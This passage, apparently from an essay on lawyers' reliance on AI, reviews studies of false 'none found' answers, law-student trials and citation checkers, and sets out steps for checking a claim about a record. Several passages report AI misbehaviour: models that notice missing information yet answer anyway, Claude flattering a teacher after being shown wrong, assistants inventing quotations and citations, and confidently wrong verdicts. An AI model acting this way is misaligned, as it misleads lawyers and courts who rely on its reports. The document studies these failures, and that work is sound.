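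*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can tell when a missing item means "no" and when it means "unknown". In one example, the model is asked whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title, and is given a list of titles without the phrase. If the list is the official index for the whole conference, the right answer is "no". If it is the top 20 results of a keyword search, or a complete index of only the main track, the right answer is "unknown". The titles are the same in each version, and only the description of the list changes.

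The researchers built 2,500 pairs like this in five subject areas, including legal and policy rules. They tested three fairly small models, first with a plain prompt and then with one that explained the rule.

| Model | False "no", plain prompt | False "no", rule explained | Needless "unknown", plain prompt | Needless "unknown", rule explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.2% | 26.9% | 21.6% | 13.2% |
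| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.8% | 13.3% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76.0% | 44.6% | 0.9% | 5.4% |

A false "no" is an answer of "no" when the evidence was incomplete or didn't cover the question. With the plain prompt, all three models made this mistake more often than they gave a needless "unknown". Explaining the rule helped, but telling the models to choose "unknown" when in doubt mostly exchanged one error for the other. For Qwen, that instruction cut false "no" answers from 26.9 to 13.0 percent but raised needless "unknown" answers from 13.2 to 30.6 percent.

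The models did worst when only the type of source implied that the evidence was incomplete. Across the prompts in the main comparison, they correctly answered "unknown" in at most 27.9 percent of these cases, and Gemma hardly ever did. These cases most resemble retrieval, in which a model receives a selection of passages. The model may write "no evidence" instead of "I found none in these passages" if the vendor's instructions don't clearly describe that selection, and lawyers usually can't see those instructions.

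Min and colleagues found a similar pattern in real conference proceedings. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the rule explained to it and could reason step by step. It correctly answered "unknown" 98.1 percent of the time when it had a complete index for only one of two collections, but only 27.8 percent of the time when it had an incomplete selection of titles from both. Larger models may do much better on these questions, and none of the real documents came from litigation. The result is still relevant because a legal product may use a small model for some steps to save money.

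*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) describes models that recognize that a question lacks essential information but answer it anyway. Additional training made two models better at both noticing missing information and declining to answer, but they still sometimes answered after noticing it. A lawyer might therefore find a warning about incomplete documents in an assistant's visible reasoning but only "no evidence" in its answer.

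The original ContractNLI task, from 2021, tests whether a model can tell that a contract doesn't mention something. The model has to decide whether each of 607 confidentiality agreements supports, contradicts or doesn't mention each of the same 17 statements. It has the whole agreement, so it can fully justify answering "not mentioned". That makes the task a fair test of reading, but it doesn't test the collection and search problems in a large case file. The right answer also depends on the standard used, as it did when Wang and colleagues relabelled some of these examples by strict logic. A "no request" answer could likewise change between the First and Third Circuits.

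### How likely is it that a request exists anyway?

None of these studies gives an error rate for an AI's claims that something is missing from a case record. But a calculation with assumed figures can show how much such a claim should change a lawyer's mind.

Suppose that, before searching, the lawyer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the evidence includes something that would legally count as a request. If it does, there is a 98 percent chance that the document is in the collection with readable text. A document that gets that far has a 90 percent chance of being among the passages the software selects, and the model has an 85 percent chance of recognizing a selected passage as a request. The assistant's recall is the product of the three:

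0.98 × 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.75

Each step looks fairly reliable, but together they miss a quarter of the requests. Assume also that the assistant wrongly reports a request in 5 percent of the records that don't contain one. In 1,000 such cases, the results would be:

| | Assistant reports a request | Assistant reports "none found" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request exists | 225 | 75 | 300 |
| No request exists | 35 | 665 | 700 |
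| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Of the 740 cases with a "none found" answer, 75, or about 10 percent, contain a request. The answer is useful because it lowers the chance that a request exists from 30 percent to 10. But a lawyer who wrote "the record contains no request" each time would be wrong in about one case out of ten. Whether she could reasonably rely on the answer when signing a motion under Rule 11 would depend on what else she had done to check.

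The remaining chance depends heavily on recall:

| Recall | Chance that a request exists after "none found" |
|---|---|
| 50% | 18% |
| 75% | 10% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 95% | 2% |
| 99% | 0.4% |

The rate of false reports matters much less. Even if the assistant never wrongly reported a request, the chance that one exists after it answers "none found" would still be about 10 percent at 75 percent recall. The lawyer's starting estimate has a larger effect. If she starts at 60 percent instead of 30, that chance is 28 percent.

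Even if the software always selected the right passage, recall would rise only to 83 percent and the remaining chance would fall only to 7 percent. If the lawyers had collected only half of the relevant messages, recall would drop to 38 percent and the remaining chance would be 22 percent. The assistant could give exactly the same answer in both cases.

The assistant may sometimes do better than this on real records, because important facts tend to appear more than once. For example, the supervisor might have forwarded the worker's message to human resources. If the assistant had an independent 75 percent chance of finding each copy, it would miss both only about 6 percent of the time. But the chances are unlikely to be independent. If the assistant searches only for the word "accommodation", or doesn't count a question about the front desk as a request, it will probably miss both copies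 for the same reason.

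## Experiments on how lawyers and law students use AI analysis

A false "none found" does no harm if the lawyer notices the error. Tests of the software alone can't measure how often lawyers notice such errors.

Measuring appropriate reliance, which Williams argues the professional rules require, takes two rates:

acceptance rate = correct outputs accepted ÷ correct outputs shown

catch rate = wrong outputs caught ÷ wrong outputs shown

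A low acceptance rate means a lawyer wastes time redoing sound analysis, and a low catch rate means the lawyer relies on the AI too much and misses its errors. Researchers need both figures because a person can get a perfect acceptance rate by accepting everything or a perfect catch rate by rejecting everything.

A single overall score can hide the difference. In this invented example, two lawyers each receive 100 answers, 10 of them wrong.

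| | Lawyer who accepts everything | Lawyer who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 90 of 90 | 80 of 90 |
| Wrong answers caught | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Right decisions overall | 90% | 88% |
| Wrong answers relied on | 10 | 2 |

The lawyer who never checks makes more right decisions overall, but she relies on five times as many wrong answers. To measure the catch rate, researchers have to know which outputs are wrong and whether each participant noticed, so they usually have to plant errors. The randomized trials with law students have mostly measured the quality of the finished work and how long it took.

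### Trials that graded the finished work

In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) report what they describe as the first randomized controlled trial of AI assistance in legal analysis. Sixty Minnesota law students learned to use GPT-4. Each then drafted a complaint, a contract, a section of an employee handbook and a client memo, with or without GPT-4 by random assignment. Graders scored the work without knowing who had used GPT-4.

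GPT-4 improved the quality of work only slightly and inconsistently, but it saved time on every kind of task. AI Frontiers' *Hyperlaw* reports a speed gain of 12 to 32 percent. The quality results are now mainly of historical interest because GPT-4 dates from 2023.

A grade for a finished document doesn't measure how often students catch the AI's errors, because a student could earn a good mark on a memo by repairing a bad AI draft or by submitting a good one unchanged.

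Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, came closer to measuring errors. They compared students working without AI with students using one of two newer tools. One was OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model. The other was Vincent AI, a vLex legal product that retrieves legal sources and bases its answers on them. According to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*, 127 students from Minnesota and Michigan took part. Law firms and the two law schools paid for the study, and OpenAI and vLex provided free access to their products.

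Both tools improved the quality of the work, and productivity rose by 50 to 130 percent on five of the six tasks. The gains were especially large for complex work such as drafting persuasive letters and analyzing complaints.

The researchers also checked the students' work for hallucinations. An earlier version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reports that students using o1-preview produced some, while students using Vincent AI produced about as many as students without AI. This is encouraging for tools that work from sources, though people can also misstate a source without AI.

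The comparison still doesn't give a catch rate, because it covers only the errors that remained at the end:

errors remaining = errors shown × (1 − catch rate)

The number of hallucinations in finished memos doesn't show how many the tool produced or how many the students caught. If two remain, the tool may have invented two things and the students caught neither, or it may have invented 20 and the students caught 18. A lawyer deciding how carefully to read the tool's output would need to know which. The number also excludes omissions, so a letter that left out the client's best fact would count as free of hallucinations.

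In Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work*, one of the researchers argues that what matters is whether lawyers with AI outperform comparable lawyers without it. That comparison can help a firm decide whether to buy a product, but it is less useful to a lawyer about to tell a court, in a signed motion, that the record contains no accommodation request. She needs to know how often someone in her position would notice if that statement were false.

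### Does AI weaken a lawyer's own grasp of the material?

A lawyer is unlikely to spot a mistake about material she doesn't understand, so if using AI reduces her understanding, she should also catch fewer mistakes. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, published in April 2026, four Minnesota law professors, Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz, tested whether using AI reduces understanding. They preregistered a prediction that students who used AI early in a project would do worse once they lost access to it.

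About 100 second- and third-year students worked on one assignment about servitudes on personal property, which are restrictions that bind later owners of an object. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, written by a consultant who commented on a draft of the paper, describes four stages:

1. Students had up to 75 minutes to read five sources and write a memo setting out the legal rule. Half of them used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half used no AI.
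2. They answered six multiple-choice questions in ten minutes, without the sources or AI.
3. They had up to 60 minutes to write a memo applying the rule to new facts, again without AI. They could consult their first memo.
4. Everyone had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini.

In the American Arbitration Association's podcast interview *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz says the AI group was instructed to upload the sources and ask for a synthesis, then read the sources, check the output against them and ask follow-up questions. Students who skipped the reading might have done much worse.

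The prediction failed. According to University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*, the AI group wrote first memos that were 50 to 70 percent better and finished them sooner. They did no worse on the comprehension questions, and they wrote better memos in the third stage, when nobody had AI. This third-stage advantage disappeared when the researchers controlled for the quality of the first memo. Schwarcz concludes that AI helped the students understand the rule and that they carried this understanding forward.

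That may be right, but the students had their first memos in front of them during the third stage, and the AI group's memos were much better. Good notes would help even a student who understood no more than the others. The closed-book questions test understanding more directly. The researchers claim only that AI did no harm on those questions, and six questions could easily be too few to detect a modest effect in either direction.

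The group without AI may also have had too little time. In the comments on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026), a reader argued that 75 minutes was too short to absorb the sources and write a memo. A co-author replied that the sources filled only 12 pages, that a trial run had shown the limit was adequate, and that the group without AI used 69 minutes on average. But an average so close to the limit suggests that many students used nearly all their time. The co-author accepted that some would have done better with more time, but said that lawyers often work to tight deadlines too.

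The packet's short length is a bigger limitation for a lawyer with a large record. A student could check everything Gemini wrote against the packet's 12 pages within the session, but a 4,000-page record is more than 300 times as long. The trial is therefore evidence for careful use of AI where the user can read all the material.

### When AI revision made good work worse

In the final stage, students with weaker memos tended to improve them when revising with AI, while students with stronger memos often made theirs worse. The students whose memos got worse had probably accepted changes they should have rejected, which is the closest the trial came to observing over-reliance.

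Schwarcz speculates that the students had little time near the end of a demanding three-hour session, and that AI can make a writer's wording less precise without her noticing, because she already knows what she meant. In the warehouse case, an edit might change "the plaintiff asked about front-desk work" to "the plaintiff discussed front-desk work", which reads just as well but omits the request.

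Some of the pattern could come from chance. Grades are imprecise, and the highest-scoring memos will include some that the graders happened to mark generously. If the graders marked the same memos again, the highest scores would tend to fall and the lowest would tend to rise. This effect, known as regression to the mean, is hard to separate from the effect of AI here because no group revised without Gemini.

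Choi and Schwarcz (2023), in *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, reported a similar pattern in law school exams, where GPT-4 helped the weakest students but the strongest did worse with it. That makes a real effect more plausible, though the exam study was small and used an older model. Neither study scored individual AI suggestions, so neither shows what share of the bad ones the students caught.

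Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that Schwarcz, drawing on the trial, advises lawyers to use AI only where they can assess and explain its reasoning, to keep it to narrow parts of a project, and to limit its use when they are tired or short of time. The advice is sensible, but the trial did not compare students who followed it with students who didn't. A lawyer who hasn't read the record, often because of a tight deadline, is in a poor position to assess the answer even to a narrow question, such as whether the record contains a request.

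### Pointing to passages or describing them

An assistant can help a lawyer read a document by marking passages or describing its contents. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues ran an experiment comparing the two for *Building a Better Lawyer* (2024), a paper posted by Harvard's center for law and economics. They collected the data in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

The 206 participants, from nine US law schools, each read three complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit), answered factual questions about them, and judged whether the plaintiff should win. They were randomly given no AI help, a one-sentence summary, highlighting in the text, or both. The highlighting was darkest on the words that had most influenced the model as it wrote its summary. The tool came from Thomson Reuters, which employed two of the researchers.

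Students without AI took just over 22 minutes on average. Students with highlighting alone took under 16 minutes, about 30 percent less. Summaries alone saved no time. Students who had both were slower than those with only highlighting, though the evidence for that difference is weaker.

Accuracy was between 85 and 88 percent in all four groups. The researchers also found no difference in how students judged the plaintiffs' cases, how long their explanations were, or whether they scrolled to the end. A small loss of quality is still possible, because the main test of equal accuracy could rule out only a gap of roughly 7 percentage points or more.

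The experiment did not test whether students could catch bad output, because Nielsen and colleagues used only complaints whose AI summaries two attorneys had both judged ready to publish. Of the 100 complaints available, 58 met that standard. The researchers call the effect of AI mistakes a key subject for future research.

The summaries had little chance to help, so this result is weak evidence that assistants should point to relevant text rather than describe it. One summary said only that the defendant had discriminated against the plaintiff because of his race by giving him different terms of employment. The students had to answer much more detailed questions, such as which state a company had an address in. A modern assistant can write a summary long enough to include such details.

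It is also unclear why highlighting worked. In a related study with the same participants, highlighting did not change how students divided their time among the parts of a complaint. The researchers considered this circumstantial evidence against the obvious explanation, that highlighting worked by marking the answers.

There is still a good reason to prefer highlights to summaries. A lawyer who follows a highlight reads the witness's own words, so a bad highlight mostly wastes her time. A bad summary can leave her with a false belief that she won't discover unless she opens the source.

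But highlighting can also make a reader more trusting. Nielsen and colleagues describe a study by Norkute and others (2021) in which two legally trained employees reviewed AI summaries of complaints. Highlighting cut their review time from 148 to 83 seconds per complaint and increased their trust in the summaries. Nobody scored the quality of their reviews, so the study can't show whether the extra trust made them miss mistakes.

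An assistant that reports no request in the record could still show the lawyer the passages that come closest to one. If the search found the message about the front desk, that message might be among them, and the lawyer could judge it for herself.

### Do confident answers put readers off their guard?

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers*, studied how people without legal training respond to legal advice from AI. In three experiments, 288 people read answers to questions about UK traffic, planning and property law, some written by lawyers and some by a language model.

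In the first two experiments, participants rated how willing they would be to act on the advice. When they didn't know who had written it, they were significantly more willing to act on the AI's advice. In the third, participants could tell the two sources apart more often than by chance, so the preference doesn't seem to depend on the texts being indistinguishable.

One question concerned a neighbor who was apparently about to knock down his house without permission. The lawyer's answer relied on section 57 of the Town and Country Planning Act 1990, while the AI's cited section 196. A reader without legal training would have trouble judging which section was the right one, and may have to judge the answers mostly by how they read.

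These ratings measure willingness to act, not how often people accept AI answers or catch errors in them. The preference appeared when the source was hidden, whereas a lawyer using an assistant knows that AI wrote the answer. The finding is more relevant to clients, who may already be persuaded by a chatbot when they come to a lawyer.

Lawyers might hope to spot weak answers by an assistant's stated confidence. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) gave three consumer AI systems 60 problems in Indian contract law and asked each system to give a verdict, cite a statute, and rate its confidence from 1 to 10.

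| System | Correct | Wrong | Wrong, with confidence of 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 53 | 7 | 4 |
| Perplexity | 46 | 14 | 9 |
| Meta AI | 41 | 19 | 19 |

All of Meta AI's wrong answers came with a confidence of at least 9, so a lawyer who checked only its less confident answers would have caught none of its mistakes. All three systems did worst on problems about recent changes in the law. One of Perplexity's answers included a made-up 7-day period for fixing a breach, when the statute requires at least 30 days' written notice.

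The prompt told each system to act as a jurist equivalent to a Supreme Court justice and to give a definitive verdict, which probably inflated the confidence scores, as John and colleagues acknowledge. The published results also don't show how many correct answers received a 9 or 10, so readers can't tell whether a lower score would have been a useful warning.

John and colleagues surveyed 380 Indian law students to find out whether students know when legal AI is wrong. About 79 percent said they had come across a fake case citation from an AI, and more than half said they checked AI output only "sometimes". Students who had seen several fakes averaged 4.2 on a five-point scale of how often they checked citations by hand, compared with 2.8 for students who had seen none.

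John and colleagues suggest that bad experiences make students more careful, but acknowledge that a survey taken at one time can't prove this. The effect could also run the other way, since students who check more citations will find more fakes. Some of the 80 students who reported never seeing a fake citation may have failed to recognize one. The survey didn't show students any wrong answers, so it couldn't measure how many they would have caught.

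### Evidence from practicing lawyers and judges

Automation bias is the tendency to go along with a computer's output even when there is reason to doubt it. Evidence from criminal courts suggests that legal professionals don't always show this bias. Many US courts use risk assessment tools, which estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a hearing. Nielsen and colleagues review research on these tools and conclude that they have usually changed decisions very little.

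A 2019 analysis combined 22 studies of risk assessment tools, covering more than 1.4 million people. After the analysts removed the studies at risk of bias, the tools had no statistically significant effect on how often people were detained or placed under similar restrictions. An earlier study estimated that about half of the practitioners required to use such tools complied only formally, and their decisions often contradicted the tool. In Travis County, Texas, however, judges released more defendants without requiring money after the county introduced a tool.

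This looks more like too little reliance than too much. But a judge setting bail sees the defendant's file and can form her own opinion before looking at a score. A lawyer who asks an AI what 4,000 pages contain often has no opinion to compare with the answer, and the answer, unlike a risk score, comes with reasons. She may therefore find it harder to disagree.

There is little direct evidence on how practicing lawyers use generative AI. Nielsen and colleagues mention a 2024 field study by Chien and Kim in which 202 legal professionals received access to AI tools and reported being more productive. These were self-reports, and people can feel productive while missing errors.

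Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Legal Fact Verification with GenAI*, interviewed 18 lawyers who handle non-court work such as company mergers and regulatory compliance. This work includes checking facts before a client signs a deal. The lawyers used generative AI for low-risk tasks such as drafting and polishing language, but limited their use of it for checking facts because they worried about accuracy, confidentiality and liability.

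The participants' caution is reassuring, but interviews can't show how well it works in practice. The sample included only 18 people, ten of whom had no more than a year and a half of experience. The researchers recruited participants through social media and personal contacts, and excluded lawyers who mainly handled litigation.

The study is more useful for its description of how lawyers check facts. A lawyer compares what the client says with official registries and outside reports, resolves contradictions, and revises her view as new documents arrive. For example, an ownership disclosure in one agreement may conflict with shareholder information in another, even though each document can look sound on its own. A lawyer who only confirms that each AI citation matches its source would miss this kind of conflict, as well as an owner whom nobody disclosed.

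### Nobody has measured how often lawyers catch omitted evidence

No published study appears to have measured how often practicing lawyers notice evidence that an AI assistant left out. The trials with law students don't provide that figure either.

The closest measurement comes from doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients. If lawyers caught errors at the same rate, they would correct about three of every ten false "none found" answers and rely on the other seven. Lawyers' actual rate could be much better or worse, because a doctor can check a short message against a patient's chart far faster than a lawyer can search a large record.

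A suitable experiment would give practicing lawyers an ordinary deadline, a case file whose contents the researchers already knew, and an AI assistant's answers to questions about the file. A few of the answers that reported finding nothing would be false, and the rest would be true so that a lawyer who distrusted every answer wouldn't get a perfect score. The false answers would also have to be fairly rare, because people who keep finding errors start looking for them.

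Until someone runs that experiment, lawyers have to judge how far the student results apply to them. The gains in speed probably carry over reasonably well to lawyers doing similar tasks, such as summarizing a short set of sources. The gains in quality are less certain, because experienced lawyers start from a higher level, and the strongest students' work improved least or even got worse.

The student trials offer much less guidance on catching omissions. An experienced employment lawyer knows what a file like the warehouse worker's usually contains. If the worker had a lifting limit and the assistant found no messages about it, the lawyer might suspect that the search had missed something. A student reading an unfamiliar packet has less sense of what it should contain.

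But a lawyer's knowledge of the case helps only if she uses it when she reads the AI's answer. The attorney in *Pauliah* had taken the depositions himself and still missed the invented testimony. Students in an experiment may be more alert than a busy lawyer, since they know that researchers will examine their work, and those in the Minnesota trial had instructions to check the sources.

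## How to check a claim about the record, step by step

A lawyer can search for evidence that the assistant may have missed, even when its answer looks right. The eight steps below are based on the failures described so far, but no published trial appears to have tested them as a procedure.

Suppose the warehouse worker's former employer wants summary judgment. Its lawyer asks an AI assistant about the 4,000-page record, and the assistant answers that the record "contains no evidence that the plaintiff made a specific request for accommodation". The worker's text message about her lifting limit is in the file, but the lawyer hasn't seen it.

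### Step 1: Restate the claim so that one document could disprove it

The assistant's sentence is hard to test because "specific request" could mean several things. The lawyer could rewrite it as "Nothing in these 4,000 pages shows that the worker, or anyone acting for her, told the employer that she needed a change at work for a medical reason."

A single page of the record could now prove him wrong. The phrase "anyone acting for her" covers a doctor's note or a relative's phone call, and "told" covers testimony about a conversation.

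This wording follows the federal guidance on accommodation requests, but some appeals courts require more. He should still search by the broad test, because a stricter search could miss documents he needs to assess. He should write the stricter test underneath so that he can later set aside any documents that don't meet it.

Restating the claim prevents an answer that is accurate only about which words appear in the record. It doesn't uncover any evidence, and if the attorney has misunderstood the law, the mistake will carry through every later step.

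### Step 2: Compare the loaded files with the case inventory

The lawyer lists what the case file should contain, such as emails, texts, the personnel file, medical notes, deposition transcripts and written discovery answers. He then compares the number of files and pages with the number the assistant can search. The software's error report isn't enough, because Relativity's Assist, for example, skips very large files without listing them as errors.

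Next he looks for pages without readable text. If the software can sort documents by how much text it extracted, he can start with the ones that have the least. A 12-page file with 40 characters is almost certainly a scan or a set of screenshots. If the software can't sort this way, he can open a few likely files, pick an unusual word on the page, and search for it. If the search doesn't return that page, its text probably isn't searchable. Someone then has to run text recognition on the files he finds or read them.

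The comparison reveals files that the lawyers collected but the assistant couldn't search. It won't reveal a message that nobody collected, because the inventory won't list it either. The employer's lawyer should therefore ask the supervisor how he communicated with his staff, and collect any missing messages.

### Step 3: Open every cited passage and read around it

Suppose the assistant supports its answer with the worker's deposition, where she answered "No" when asked whether she had ever filled out an accommodation form. The quotation is accurate, but on the next page she adds that she texted her supervisor instead.

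A lawyer who reads a few pages on either side of each citation can catch invented testimony, like the quotations in *Pauliah*, and real testimony taken out of context. For messages, the lawyer should read the whole thread, because the supervisor's reply ("I'll see what I can do about the desk") may show how he understood the question.

In this example, the lawyer is lucky that the page after the citation refers to the text message. If the assistant had cited only the personnel file, he could have read every word around its citations without learning that the message existed.

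### Step 4: Ask for the best evidence against the claim

"Confirm that the plaintiff never requested accommodation" shows the model which answer the attorney wants. He could instead write: "Quote every passage that mentions the worker's health or physical limits, or any change to her duties. Include weak examples, and do not decide whether any of them is a request."

That prompt asks for anything that could disprove the claim and doesn't reveal which side he represents. It also asks for passages rather than descriptions, as in the highlighting experiment, so he can judge the words himself. He should start a new conversation, because models in the hint experiments often switched to an answer they had supposedly given before and seldom acknowledged the reason. If the product can review files one by one, he should use that mode and ask for an answer about each message.

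Arguing with the assistant is much less useful than reading the source. In Dorf on Law's *AI Legal Research and Thoreau's Warning* (2026), a law teacher describes asking Claude about a point that had come up in class. Claude replied that the teacher was mistaken and cited five cases. The teacher read them and found that Claude was completely wrong. When told so, Claude answered that the teacher was "absolutely right to push back". It might have said the same to someone who was wrong, so its reply added nothing to what the cases had already shown.

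A neutrally worded prompt can recover a passage that the model read but didn't count as a request. It may also return a dozen irrelevant passages, but an attorney can reject those in minutes. If the assistant's search never selects the text message, though, the model still can't quote it.

### Step 5: Search by people, dates and ordinary words

The lawyer does this step with ordinary search, without the assistant. He should search for words a warehouse worker would type on her phone, which are rarely the words in a statute.

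| Search | What it looks for |
|---|---|
| All messages between the worker and her supervisor, in date order | A request in any words |
| lift, carry, heavy, pounds, lbs | A physical limit |
| doctor, Dr., clinic, surgery, note | A medical reason |
| front desk, reception, light duty, sit, other job | A change at work |

The search by people and dates is the most valuable because it doesn't depend on guessing her words. The word searches cover everyone else, including a co-worker who wrote that "she can't lift anything till spring". They also avoid the limit on how many passages a model can read, though a common word such as "note" may return hundreds of pages.

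These searches would miss the text message if it existed only as a screenshot without searchable text, or if she had written "my back is shot, can I swap with Dana?" to a manager he didn't think of.

### Step 6: Read the likeliest sources in full

Most of the 4,000 pages are unlikely to contain a request. The worker's messages with her supervisor, both of their depositions, her personnel file, and her medical notes might come to 400 pages. At 100 pages an hour, the attorney could read them in four hours.

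Reading in full catches requests that no search term would match. It also catches those that depend on several lines together, such as a question about the front desk that makes sense only after a message about a doctor's visit two days earlier. A person can also read screenshots, regardless of how the software processed them.

The search may still have missed a request in an unlikely place, such as a group chat about swapping shifts. If discovery is still open, the lawyer can reduce that risk by asking the worker to identify, under oath, every time she asked for different work. She may forget one, but she knows far more about her own messages than a search tool can find.

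### Step 7: Have a lawyer apply the legal test

By now there may be several candidates. In the table, all but the text message are new inventions.

| Candidate | Asks for a change? | Gives a medical reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Text about the lifting limit and the front desk | Arguably | Yes |
| Email asking for the front desk because "the hours are better" | Yes | No |
| Supervisor's testimony that she "mentioned her back" | No | Yes |
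| Blank accommodation form in the personnel file | No | No |

Only the text message arguably has both elements. The lawyer has to decide whether a reasonable jury could read the question as a request, and whether the governing court would expect the sender to name a condition or ask more directly.

He also has to read the candidates together. Someone who read the email and the testimony separately would reject both. But if she emailed the supervisor an hour after telling him about her back, a court might well treat the email and the conversation as one request. An assistant that answers about one document at a time could miss this.

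Legal review corrects the error when an assistant finds the right document but applies the wrong test. But two competent lawyers may disagree about the front-desk question, and the employer's lawyer has a reason to prefer "no". A colleague who isn't working on the motion could judge the candidates first.

### Step 8: Word the filing to match the search, and keep a log

Once the lawyer has found the text message, he can't honestly tell the court that the record contains nothing resembling a request. He can quote the message and argue that it is legally insufficient, which is much safer than leaving the worker's lawyer to produce it in reply.

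If he had found no request, these steps still wouldn't justify writing "the record contains no request." He could write that the worker's deposition, her personnel file and her messages with her supervisor contain none, because he has read all of them. If she answered the question about earlier requests under oath, he could write that she identified none. A reader can check either statement against a few documents.

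The log should record the tool and the date, the files the tool could and couldn't search, the exact prompts, the search terms, what each person read, and why the lawyer rejected each candidate. This record would help him show that his inquiry was reasonable under Rule 11 and that he matched his checking to the tool and the task, as recommended in the ABA's Opinion 512. A colleague could also use it to see that nobody searched for "light duty".

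### Why a random sample can't rule out one message

Lawyers already use random samples in technology-assisted review to estimate how many relevant documents remain among those the software marked as irrelevant. That estimate is useful because discovery requires a reasonable search, which can miss some documents.

Suppose the employer's lawyer reads 300 pages chosen at random from the 4,000 and finds no request. If 1 percent of the pages contained one, the chance of drawing 300 pages without any would be about 5 percent:

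0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

He can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that no more than about 1 percent of the pages contain a request. Dividing 3 by the sample size closely approximates this upper limit whenever a large sample finds nothing. But 1 percent of 4,000 pages is 40 pages, and he needs to know whether even one page contains a request.

If a single page holds the decisive message, a sample of 300 of the 4,000 pages has a 7.5 percent chance of including it. He would have to read 3,800 pages to have a 95 percent chance of finding it. If he initially thought there was a 10 percent chance that such a page existed, finding nothing in his sample should lower that only to about 9.3 percent.

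Sampling works for problems that affect many pages. If 30 of the 300 pages have no readable text, text recognition has probably failed on about a tenth of the record, and he should fix that before running any search. For the request itself, four hours with the most likely sources are far more useful than three hours with random pages.

### Lawyers who let AI check AI

An AI model can miss fake citations when asked to check a brief, whether it is the model that helped write the brief or a different one. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York trademark case that ended in a default judgment, the defendant's lawyer said that he had found cases through an internet search and put his brief through three rounds of AI review. According to The National Law Review (2026), 14 of the 60 cases he cited did not exist, and others had misattributed quotations.

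Judge Failla ordered him to explain himself. His response appeared to be AI-generated too and contained another false citation. He then proposed a reply brief that cited yet another nonexistent case. He had access to legal research tools through a bar library. Failla held that even if she believed his whole account, he would have violated Rule 11 by submitting cases he hadn't read. On October 9, 2026, she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 to the attorney who had uncovered and reported the false citations.

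In the Louisiana case *Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers*, one of the plaintiff's lawyers had Claude write a brief and gave the draft to a law clerk, who found invented quotations. According to Judge Jerry Edwards Jr.'s order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the lawyer then told Claude about the errors and trusted it to correct them. Claude invented more. The Straits Times reports that he filed the result without reviewing it, and that the judge found seven quotations that either did not appear in the cited decisions or misrepresented them. On May 18, 2026, Edwards fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

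A model that doesn't have the court decisions can only replace one plausible quotation with another. Similarly, asking an assistant whether it is sure that the record contains no request doesn't make it read more pages. It may rewrite its answer from the passages it already has.

### How well do automated checkers work?

Recent tests show more about what a well-designed checker can do than the cases of these two lawyers, who used AI carelessly. The simplest arrangement gives the checker both the claim and the page that supposedly supports it.

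In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) took real citations from court opinions and legal briefs and altered them so that some cited a different case and others cited the right case but the wrong page. He then asked each model whether the citation supported the claim, providing the text of the cited page when the citation named one. The table shows results on court opinions for four of the fourteen model configurations.

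| Checker | Wrong cases caught | Wrong pages caught | Valid citations wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 60.6% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 99.8% | 59.8% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% |

The wrong cases were easy to spot because they came from unrelated documents. When the models accepted a wrong page, it was because the page was about the same subject as the claim. When told to check that the cited page supported the claim, the models caught 10 to 28 percentage points more of the wrong pages in court opinions, but they also raised more false alarms.

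Some of these misses may not be real mistakes, since a neighboring page can also support a claim. When three legal analysts labeled a small sample, they agreed with the expected answers 84 to 88 percent of the time. But the gap between wrong cases and wrong pages is far too large for neighboring pages to explain. The same problem can arise in a deposition. A supervisor might discuss the company's accommodation policy on page 40 and deny receiving a request on page 62. A checker that responds mainly to the subject could accept either page, so a person still has to do step 3.

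A checker that must find the source itself has a harder job. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested models on 1,300 brief excerpts, many with planted errors, and let them search legal databases and the web. GPT-5 caught 84.4 percent of the errors with these tools and 58.2 percent without them, but only 40.8 percent of the items it flagged with the tools were wrong. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, caught fewer errors (62.8 percent), but 76.1 percent of its flags were right.

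GPT-5 caught 95.2 percent of the altered quotations and 83.2 percent of the misstated holdings, but only 52.8 percent of the wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack the official page numbers. Errors were much more common in these excerpts than in most filings, so a lawyer checking an ordinary brief should expect a larger share of the flagged errors to be false alarms.

Some of the checkers made a mistake that closely resembles a false absence claim. The test included 132 correct citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a free database of court decisions, did not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9 percent of them as errors, apparently treating a gap in one database as proof that the case was invented. GPT-5 flagged 25 percent and verified 40 of the citations through other sources.

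GPT-5 also hit its 30-step limit on 29.5 percent of the excerpts, though a typical excerpt contained only two case citations. Running out of steps accounted for more than a third of the missed errors that Liu and colleagues examined. A lawyer who sees no flag beside a citation can't assume the checker reached it.

### When does a second tool add independent evidence?

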